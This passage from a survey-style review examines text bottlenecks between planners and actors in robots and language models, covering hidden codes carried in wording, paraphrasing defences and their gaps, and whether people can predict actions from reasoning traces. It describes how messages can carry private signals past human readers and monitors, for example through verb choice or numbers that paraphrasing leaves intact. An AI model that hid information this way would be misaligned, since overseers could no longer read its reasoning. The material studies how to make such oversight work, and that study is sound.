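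### One word instead of its probability

To close the route through soft signals, the planner picks a word and sends only that word. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage in a way that shows what this removes:

leakage = I(y; ĉ | c)

Here y is the label, ĉ the soft scores and c the plain yes-or-no values. The formula measures how much information the soft scores add about the label beyond the plain values. An actor that receives only c can't use that extra information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data whose concepts reveal nothing about the label. Classifiers with soft scores were still highly accurate, while those with plain values fell to about 50%, as expected.

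Recall the planner that told an arm without a camera where to reach by giving the wanted colour a probability of 0.9 (left) or 0.6 (right). If the planner instead draws one word at random from the same probabilities, "red" is equally likely whichever side the wanted block is on:

½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = ½ × 0.6 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.5

The arm's success then falls back to 50%. But if the planner sent 100 draws, they would split close to 90–10 or 60–40, and the arm could again tell the sides apart almost every time. A list of samples therefore reveals nearly as much as the probabilities.

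An actor that receives only a single word also loses the planner's genuine uncertainty. The planner can still write "probably the red block" for a person to read, but the actor does not see the "probably". Training also becomes harder. *Markovian Transformers* had to use reinforcement learning, with runs of about ten hours each and a total computing cost of about $20,000.

### Frozen actors, menus and rephrased messages

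A frozen actor can't learn a new meaning for "red" from its planner, as the caption systems showed, and an actor that serves several planners is less able to adapt to any one of them. The drawback of freezing is that the actor can't get better at carrying out instructions while the planner trains.

A fixed menu of N messages limits each choice to log₂ N bits. Each meaning should appear only once, because a choice between "pick up the red block" and "grab the red block" carries one bit that a reader would ignore. Menu entries can still change meaning during training, as those for swordmen and spearmen did in MiniRTS, so a menu works best with a frozen actor. A short menu can also hurt performance, as it did in that game.

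Designers who want to allow free text can instead penalise some of its features during training. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025) trained a language model to write summaries, rewarding it for successful communication. In the runs where the reward rose, the summaries became longer and more like the original passage, though the model never learned to copy a whole passage. A penalty on surprisal, which is high for text to which a language model assigns low probability, greatly reduced these changes. When the penalties had a large weight, the reward was also higher with the surprisal penalty than with a length penalty. The tendency to copy matters for oversight because a planner that describes the whole scene to the actor leaves the decision to the actor.

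A third model can also rephrase each message before the actor reads it. This model should receive only the message, because if it could see the scene, it might add information. Rephrasing removes codes that depend on exact wording, such as using a bulleted list for one action and a numbered list for another.

Anthropic's 2025 *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* tested whether a reasoning model relied on steps hidden in the wording of its reasoning. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase 10,000 correct reasoning traces on maths problems from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They then trained the underlying base model, which had not yet learned to reason this way, on the paraphrases. If the original wording had carried important hidden steps, this model should have done worse than one trained on the original traces. The two were about equally accurate on 1,500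 attempts at problems from the MATH benchmark.

The reasoning was clearly necessary, because models trained on an empty trace, or on counting from 1 to 3,000 before answering, did poorly. The wording therefore seems to have contributed little beyond its meaning. A paraphrase may leave part of a code intact, but the gap was small enough to limit what such a code could have contributed. If rewording had removed only a fifth of the code, for example, its full effect would be about five times the gap. The experiment covered one early model and one subject, and it did not test for codes in the content, such as choosing to mention a hat.

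Rephrasing also leaves numbers unchanged. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) had a model extract answers to maths contest problems from finished reasoning. Masking every letter in the text raised the model's accuracy from 91.3% to 96.0%, while masking only the final answer lowered it to 73.3%. The model relied mostly on numbers and symbols, so rewording the text would hardly affect its accuracy.

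The Anthropic experiment changed the training data, but a text bottleneck would need rephrasing at run time, which proved harder. In an exploratory test, asking the model to divide its thoughts into blocks lowered its accuracy on MATH by 7%, even without any paraphrasing. Rephrasing short instructions between separate models would probably do less harm, because the planner doesn't have to continue from a rewritten version of its own thoughts.

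### Hiding part of the picture

Most robots need a camera to grasp anything, so a compromise is to show the actor only the parts of the image it needs for the movement.

*PEEK* (Zhang, Memmel and colleagues, 2025) comes close to making text the only path, though its purpose is to make robots more reliable rather than easier to interpret. A vision-language model reads the image and the request and writes two lists of coordinates. The first is a path for the gripper, which the system draws onto the image in red. The second marks relevant points, and the system blacks out everything except a square around each one, with sides 8% as long as the image's. The robot policy receives the edited image, the state of the robot and the request.

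Hiding the rest of the image made the policies more successful. Zhang and colleagues report that, in 535 real-world trials, success rates were 2 to 3.5 times higher for two kinds of policy and 41.4 times higher for a policy trained only in simulation. The last ratio is so large mainly because that policy rarely succeeded without help. These gains come from the path as well as the masking, but they show that a robot can work with far less than the full image.

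PEEK is not a text bottleneck, because the drawn path guides the arm without words and the policy also receives the request. The mask can also reveal the answer: if it shows only the red block, the arm can take the right block without a message. For the choice to depend on the message, the mask has to show both blocks and hide the pointing person, and whatever selects the visible regions must have no information about which block the user wants. *RoboGround* (2025) also gives its policy masks of the target and the place to put it, but the policy still receives the full image and the instruction, so the masks guide attention without withholding any information.

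Masking reduces safety. Each query to PEEK's vision-language model takes 4 to 6 seconds, and the policy keeps the old mask until the next result, so it can't react if someone reaches onto the table outside the visible squares. A separate emergency stop with access to the full image could protect the person. This would add another side channel, but it could only stop a movement.

### Keeping the action that matches the plan

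Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, leave the image with the actor and check what each possible action would achieve. They trained π0, an existing robot policy, to alternate between writing the next step of a plan, such as "pick up the soup", and acting on it. On familiar tasks its text was reliable, and most failures came from the movements, as when the arm took the cream cheese instead of the soup. Their method, SEAL, works without further training:

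1. The policy writes the next step of the plan.
2. From the camera images, the user's instruction and this step, it samples ten action sequences. Each one lasts until the policy would write again.
3. Ten copies of the simulator run the sequences to find out how each would end.
4. GPT-4o receives the written step, an image from the start of the task and images of the predicted result, and judges whether the result fulfils the step. The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

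One baseline, V-GPS, also samples ten candidates but picks the one with the highest learned estimate of future reward, without a written plan. All policies in the table trained on the same 100 LIBERO tasks, and each figure is the average success rate over a set of tasks, with 50 trials per task.

| Tasks | π0, no text | V-GPS, no text | Written plan | Written plan and SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
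| Familiar | 85% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Rephrased instruction | 73% | 71% | 86% | 95% |
| Objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 81% | 91% |
| Objects added or replaced | 84% | 83% | 91% | 98% |
| New background and camera position | 28% | 23% | 25% | 45% |
| New combinations of familiar steps | 16% | 16% | 38% | 53% |

SEAL raised the success rate of the policy with a written plan by 7 to 20 points. It can't help if none of the ten sequences is right. After training on only ten tasks, the policy succeeded on 18% of new combinations without SEAL and 16% with it.

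The results look better in simulation than they would on a real robot. The copies used the same simulator as the test, and after each choice the system moved every copy to the end state of the successful one. The predictions were therefore almost perfect, and the robot could in effect try each step ten times and keep a good attempt. For real robots, Wu and colleagues suggest a learned world model or a digital replica, either of which would sometimes be wrong. GPT-4o also makes mistakes, mainly when judging whether the gripper is touching an object or when one object hides another. Average computing time per step rose from 147 milliseconds with one sample to 347 milliseconds with ten. Each GPT-4o query takes 7 to 10 seconds, although it runs in the background.

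SEAL enforces agreement between text and action, which is not the same as a bottleneck. The actor still has the image and the user's instruction, and may draw all ten candidates from those. The text then selects among the candidates, which adds at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per step. Suppose someone changes "soup" to "butter" in the plan, and a tenth of the policy's sequences would end with the butter. The chance that at least one of ten does so is

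1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If only one sequence in a hundred would, the chance is about 10%. The written step can block an action, which the critic in Foutter and colleagues' training can't do at run time, but it can't make the arm do something the policy would hardly ever propose. GPT-4o also has no images of the movement, so it could miss a collision that leaves no trace in the final picture.

### An acceptance test with four replacement messages

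A builder can test a finished system by replacing the message and recording what the actor does. The table shows four replacements applied to idealised versions of the block-picking arm. With the original message, every version picks the wanted block every time.

- The first arm has no camera and obeys a message that names a side.
- The second also has no camera, but has learned with its planner to use "left" for right and "right" for left.
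- The third gets a message that names only a colour. Its planner writes "pick up" if the wanted block is on the left and "grab" if it is on the right.
- The fourth ignores the message and follows a pointing finger.

| Replacement message | Ordinary meaning | Reversed meaning | Code in the verb | Follows the finger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Side or colour swapped for the other | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
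| Plain message from another planner | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% |

The first three arms all have strict wiring, but only the first keeps the ordinary meaning of the words. In a strict bottleneck like the first, an actor given a blank message should behave the same way in every scene and do no better than chance. Given a swapped message, it should do what the new words describe as reliably as it did what the old ones described. Its success should not change when the message comes from another competent planner or is faithfully paraphrased. The blank message and the plain message from another planner are enough to tell the four arms apart. The other two tests help to find the cause, since the swap shows whether the named side or colour has any effect and the paraphrase shows whether the exact wording does.

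For a partial bottleneck, these predictions apply only to the choice the message is meant to settle. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows why a reaction in the network isn't enough. The study kept the scene fixed and replaced instructions with other valid targets, arbitrary nouns or unrelated sentences. The policies' intermediate action predictions responded, but the words contributed only weakly to the final action, and attention could stay on the original object.

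As with the edit tests on LIBERO, the scene has to allow several tasks. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks, Lian and colleagues found that a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials, and one trained with them in 47.8%. Detecting this 3.2-point gap with 80% power would take about 3,800 trials per condition by the usual formula. With two blocks and an even choice between them, a few dozen trials are enough.

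Success rates can also hide the effect of a message. *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (Pal, Bau and Singh, 2026) tested five language models on 100 medical calculations with blank reasoning, their own reasoning or another model's, after removing any stated answers. Average accuracy was 29% with blank reasoning and 32% with the models' own. But when all five read the same text, the share of matching answers rose from 25% to as much as 66%, and some of these shared answers were wrong. The text clearly influenced the models' answers, although it was only a partial bottleneck because they could still see the problem.

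Messages that work for an unfamiliar reader are good evidence against a private code. The reasoning in *Markovian Transformers* also helped Mistral, Phi and the much older GPT-2 predict the answers, although none of them had trained with the model that wrote it. Reinforcement learning doesn't always make text more private. When Pal and colleagues trained a small DeepSeek model on the medical problems, agreement among other models reading its reasoning rose from 11% to 39%. The other models' accuracy stayed at about 30%, so the text had become easier to follow without becoming more correct.

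Two controls make the results easier to interpret. The first restores the original message unchanged, as in the edit tests. The second keeps the message and changes the scene. *LA4VLA* (2026) does this with short commands, such as moving an object to the left, whose direction of movement is easy to measure. With a strict actor, the second control needs no statistics, because the same text and random seed should produce the same action in every scene, apart from hardware rounding differences. If they don't, something other than the message is reaching the actor.

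### The price in accuracy and speed

A fresh call and a single sampled word add little overhead at run time. A model can read a short message in one parallel pass, whereas writing it takes one pass per token. Rephrasing each message requires another model call, and a long planning text delays the robot's movement. Robots can reduce this delay by reusing one message for many movements, but the text may then be out of date when the arm acts on it.

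For questions and other tasks that fit into words, losing about 4 points of accuracy seems acceptable if someone actually needs to rely on the text. The loss on MMLU shows that builders have to measure the drop in accuracy for each task. A sentence can't describe a grasp precisely enough, so for physical tasks it makes more sense to set the actor's goal through the message, keep the user's request away from the actor, freeze the actor, and show it a part of the image that doesn't reveal the goal. Each of these measures has some evidence, but none of the experiments combines them all, so their combined effect on performance is still unknown.

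## Whether people can predict the action from the text

A person who reads a message may expect the wrong action even if the message fully determines it. This can happen with the arm that has learned that "left" means right, or with a program that has a misleading comment. Conversely, the arm that follows a pointing finger can be easy to predict even though it ignores its message. Editing the text therefore can't show how well people predict the action from it; that requires asking them to make predictions.

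Whether people can predict the action also depends on the reader. After watching the reversed arm a few times, most people would work out the code and predict its actions correctly.

### Text that explains and text that gives the answer away

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* measures simulatability as how much more accurately an observer predicts the output when given the text and the input than when given the input alone. It also separates texts that leak the output from texts that don't. A text leaks if the observer can predict the output from it without seeing the input.

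Let x be the input and e the text, and let C be 1 if the observer's prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. For each of the two groups, the method averages the improvement

C(x, e) − C(x)

and the final score is the plain average of the two results:

LAS = ½ (LAS_leaking + LAS_not leaking)

In a hypothetical example, a robot arm writes a message before each of 100 picks. In 80 picks, the message is like "take the left block", and a reader can predict the action from the text alone. In the other 20, it is like "take the one that matches the cup", and a reader also needs to see the table to predict the action.

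| Message | Trials | Correct from scene alone | Correct from scene and message | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the action away | 80 | 60 (75%) | 80 (100%) | +25 points |
| Doesn't | 20 | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) | −10 points |

The messages raise the observer's accuracy from 72% to 90%, a gain of 18 points. The adjusted score is (25 − 10) / 2 = 7.5 points, because it gives the 20 confusing messages the same total weight as the 80 clear ones. The 18-point gain is the better measure for messages meant to reveal the action in advance.

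The difference was large in practice. The paper trained a small language model, T5, as the observer to predict the outputs of several question-answering systems. The table gives results for commonsense questions with three possible answers. In the first row, the observer predicted a person's answers.

| Who writes the explanation | Observer's accuracy | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 90.1% | 14.7 |
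| A network that explains the answer it has given | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| A network whose explanation a classifier reads along with the question | 82.2% | 3.8 |
| The same, with one explanation for every possible answer | 88.5% | 10.3 |

Explanations written after the answer gave the highest accuracy, but their adjusted score was indistinguishable from zero. The last two systems are partial bottlenecks because the classifier receives both the question and the text. In the third row, the explanations mostly revealed the answer on questions where the observer could have guessed it without them.

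T5 is an imperfect stand-in for a person. When three of the researchers acted as the observer on 600 examples, their scores for individual cases correlated only moderately with T5's (0.29). People were better at predicting people and T5 was better at predicting models, by 12.8 points on average. One likely reason is that T5 had trained on the models' outputs and could learn habits a person wouldn't expect, just as someone can learn the reversed arm's code.

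Asking people whether they like an explanation also can't replace testing whether they can predict the action from it. In the same study, crowdworkers gave higher ratings to explanations that leaked the answer, and their ratings didn't track the adjusted score.

### Predicting the answer to a different question

A text that states an agent's current action may tell a reader little about its next one. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested counterfactual simulatability, which is how well a reader can use a model's explanation of one answer to predict its answers to related questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, the reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. If it does, the explanation described the model's behaviour correctly, even though the model is wrong about penguins.

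In one case, GPT-4 wrote that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. The explanation was coherent and plausible, and a reader would expect GPT-4 to write that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it wrote the opposite.

Chen and colleagues measure the precision and generality of explanations. Precision is the share of the reader's predictions that match the model's answers, so six matches out of eight predictions give 75%. Readers could decide that an explanation didn't settle a question, and such questions don't count towards precision. Generality is one minus the average similarity of the questions on which the reader can make a prediction. An explanation about birds in general covers more varied questions than one about eagles.

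On yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, human readers' precision was 77% for GPT-3.5. For GPT-4, it was 81% when the model reasoned before answering and 84% when it explained its answer afterwards. Guessing would give about 50%. These figures cover only the questions that readers thought the explanation settled, which was about 59% of those generated. The experiment had no group of readers without explanations, so it doesn't show how much of the precision came from the text.

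Plausible explanations were no more precise than implausible ones. The correlation between plausibility and precision was about 0.02, although raters agreed with one another reasonably well about plausibility (0.38). Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore not make it more predictable.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. Readers first predicted a model's answers to changed questions from its original answer alone, then predicted them again with an explanation. They report that explanations helped both people and language models acting as readers. Accuracy rose by about 30 points on average for a weaker model and about 15 for a stronger one.

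Part of the increase may come from the readers' willingness to answer. On one type of question, the weaker model was only 40.5% accurate without explanations, worse than a coin toss, probably because it could decline to predict and declining counted as an error. If so, an explanation that merely led it to guess would have raised its score. The stronger model had less room to improve because it already predicted fairly well without explanations. In both studies, reasoning written before the answer was about as useful to readers as an explanation written afterwards.

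Texts need to generalise this well when someone reads one rule and then lets a policy run under it for thousands of steps, but not when the agent writes the reader a new message before every action.

### Rules written from good and bad episodes

Srivastava, Colas and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*, trained agents that write such rules. The method repeats three steps:

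1. The agent acts in its environment and records its episodes and rewards.
2. A language model receives the episodes with the highest and the lowest rewards and writes a rule that separates them, such as "Upon observing RED, take SOUTH".
3. The agent updates its policy, using both the rule and its recorded experience.

When the language model was given only good episodes, with no bad ones for contrast, it often picked out features that had nothing to do with the reward.

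How the rule enters the update depends on the agent. In the maze task, the agent keeps a table Q of how valuable each action is in each position. A language model reads the rule and gives every action a probability π_rule. When the agent estimates the value of a move, it looks ahead to the next position s and assumes that it will take the action a with the highest

Q(s, a) + λ log π_rule(a | s)

where λ sets the weight of the rule. Suppose λ is 0.25, and the rule gives north a probability of 0.9 and east 0.1. If the table values north at 0.5 and east at 0.6, the sums are 0.47 and 0.02, and the rule decides in favour of north. If experience raises the value of east to 1.2, its sum is 0.62 and east wins despite the rule.

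The rule is therefore not a text bottleneck in the strict sense, because the policy also learns directly from experience. The trained maze agent chooses each move by taking the action with the highest value in its table, without reading the rule. Srivastava and colleagues designed the method this way so that it would also work when words can't describe the whole policy. When they had the language model choose the moves from the final rules instead, it solved none of the mazes in the time allowed.

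They tried the method on five tasks.

| Task | What a rule might say | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents find hidden balls, communicating only in numbers | Choose the same number as your partner | The agents settled on the convention that people prefer |
| An agent crosses a maze where colours hint at the best move | Go south on red | No faster in the first maze, but faster in a new one with the same colours |
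| A speaker describes coloured shapes and a listener redraws them | Give exact coordinates | More accurate drawings |
| A speaker describes bird photos and an image generator redraws them | Describe the bird's colouring accurately | Better images by all three measures (colour, background, species) |
| A robot arm lifts a heavy paper bag | Grasp the middle, not the handles | Higher reward than without rules, also with a new bag |

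The first task comes closest to testing whether people can predict the action. Any fixed code between numbers and balls earns full reward, so "3" could mean the second ball, much as "red" came to mean "left". People expect "3" to mean ball 3. After 6,000 episodes, the listener's behaviour had a similarity of 0.97 to this convention on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity was 0.65 with rules written from mislabelled episodes, and lower for agents without any rules. Someone who expected the ordinary meaning would usually have been right about the trained listener, although Srivastava and colleagues calculated the similarity and did not ask anyone to predict the listener's actions.

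### Three studies of people using the rules

Srivastava and colleagues did recruit people for three other experiments.

| Participants | What they did | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 university students | Solved a maze of which they saw only the parts they had visited | A rule from a similar maze, a map of the best moves in that maze, or no help | Fewest steps with the rule, which students also found more useful than the map |
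| 20 crowdworkers | Redrew ten images of shapes from descriptions | Five descriptions written under a rule and five written without one | Faster and more accurate with the rule |
| 12 crowdworkers | Described bird photos for an image generator | Half received a rule and half did not | Better images, with a significant difference for colour and species |

The paper shows the sizes of these effects only in graphs, and the groups were small, especially in the last study. In the second study, 55% of participants preferred the descriptions written under a rule. Most of the others preferred the original descriptions because they left more freedom, but that freedom didn't help with copying an image.

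These experiments show that the rules help people do a task, but not that they help people predict the agent. In the maze study, the rule was more useful than the map in the new maze, but it would have been worse for predicting the agent. The map had an arrow in every cell, so a student could have used it to predict every move of an agent that had learned the best route through the old maze, but most of those arrows no longer applied in the new one. The rule contained the part that carried over, but a reader would have had to guess the agent's move on every uncoloured cell.

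A rule such as "go south on red" can help people in these mazes even if the agent doesn't follow it. To test whether people can predict the agent's actions, an experimenter would show them the rule and the agent's position and ask where the agent will go next.

### Thoughts that announce the next action

Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, used a script rather than human readers to measure whether an agent's text predicts its actions. Their agent moves through a simulated grid of nine rooms with coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors, following missions such as putting one object next to another. At every step, one network writes a thought like "open red door to explore", and a second chooses an action from the thought, the mission and everything the agent has seen so far. The text is only a partial bottleneck because the second network also receives the mission directly.

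Hu and Clune trained their agent on a million demonstrations by a hand-written solver. They used fixed rules to translate the solver's internal plan into sentences and added a little random noise. The thoughts in the training data therefore came from the plan that produced the actions. Most robot traces lack this advantage because another model wrote them to fit recorded movements.

The score is the share of actions other than navigation, such as picking something up or opening a door, that the agent had announced in its thoughts beforehand. It was near-perfect, even for missions much longer and more complicated than those in training. However, announcements that the agent never acts on don't lower the score, so an agent could score well even if its thoughts often led a reader to expect the wrong thing.

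After training the agent, Hu and Clune declared some behaviour unsafe, such as touching anything red or picking up a ball, and halted the agent whenever one of its thoughts mentioned that behaviour. This removed almost all of the unsafe behaviour, even when the mission was to pick up the forbidden object. The published measure counts the episodes in which something unsafe happened, so it doesn't show how often they halted the agent unnecessarily.

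The researchers also read the agent's thoughts. An early version did well in training but often failed in tests, where its thoughts kept switching between the same wrong plans. They realised that it had trained only with the solver's perfect thoughts and had never practised recovering from a bad one. Letting it increasingly act on its own thoughts during training solved the problem. This is a single case with no comparison group, but reading the text evidently helped the researchers find a fault that the success rate alone would not have explained.

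The thoughts in this small world were short phrases built from fixed templates, whereas a modern reasoning model writes long, free-form text.

### Which sentence made the difference?

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell which parts of a model's reasoning text matter. They had two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, solve 15 school maths problems. They then deleted one sentence at a time from the reasoning and had the model write a later sentence again. They counted the later sentence as dependent on the deleted one if its meaning clearly changed.

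Eighty people with university degrees answered 50 questions each. Each question showed a piece of reasoning and four sentences that came before a target sentence. When the researchers deleted each of the four, exactly one deletion changed the target. Participants had to pick the sentence responsible, and they were shown how the target would begin without it.

| Predictions | Correct |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% |
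| All participants | 29.0% |
| Best participant | 48% |
| Questions about DeepSeek-R1 | 37.8% |
| Questions about Qwen3-32B | 20.9% |
| Most popular answer, where at least half agreed | 40% |

Participants did no better if they took longer, had studied a technical subject or knew more about AI. They often agreed with one another, but even on the 25 questions where at least half chose the same sentence, their choice was usually wrong.

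One example suggests why the task was so hard. A problem asks how far a runner goes in a week of 60-metre sprints, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." That sentence depended on an earlier one in the reasoning, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model went on to a different step first. Another earlier sentence repeats the distance and looks like the obvious source, but deleting it made no difference, presumably because the model could still find the distance in the problem.

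A participant who chose the sentence with the distance was wrong about the effect of the deletion but may have been right about where the model normally gets the number. The same problem arose with robots that could use the image when their trace was missing. The test is therefore a strict one for readers, and it measures something narrower than understanding. It also reveals little about whether people can predict the outcome, because both models solved all 15 problems and anyone who could do the arithmetic could have predicted the final answers without reading the reasoning.

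*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured how much each reasoning step influenced the answer and compared this with how important the step seemed from its text. The most influential steps were fairly easy to identify from the text when the answer was wrong, but could hardly be identified when it was right. This is somewhat encouraging for finding the cause of a known failure, but less so for oversight in advance, because the reader doesn't yet know whether the answer will be wrong.

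To stop a robot from taking the wrong block, a person only has to know which block it will take. To predict what it will do in another scene, or to correct it by changing the text, they need to know which sentence influenced its choice.

### Predicting a robot's movements

None of these experiments asked people to predict the physical actions of a current reasoning VLA. Their participants predicted yes-or-no answers, picked out sentences or carried out tasks of their own. The annotator who compared Alpamayo's driving traces judged whether they fit the scene but did not predict the car's path from them.

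Results from question answering may not apply to robots and self-driving cars. A robot's trace often names the object it will reach for, which should make prediction easier than in the Casablanca example. But movement can also depend on details of the image that the trace leaves out, as when a car's planned path responded to a hazard that the text never mentioned. Someone who read only the text would predict that the car drives on.

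A direct test would be fairly easy to run. The experimenter could show people the scene and the trace, stop the recording before the robot moves, and ask which object it will pick up. A second group would see only the scene. With two equally likely objects, that group should be right about half the time. If the trace raised accuracy to 80%, about 40 independent predictions per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The trace would have to be wrong in some scenes, to expose a robot that ignores its text. Asking about the object and the path separately would also make sense.

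How well people predict the action also depends on how long they have to read. Participants in Levy and colleagues' study took a median of 44 seconds per question, whereas Hi Robot can issue a new command every second. People working from a paused recording could therefore predict much better than an operator watching the robot live.
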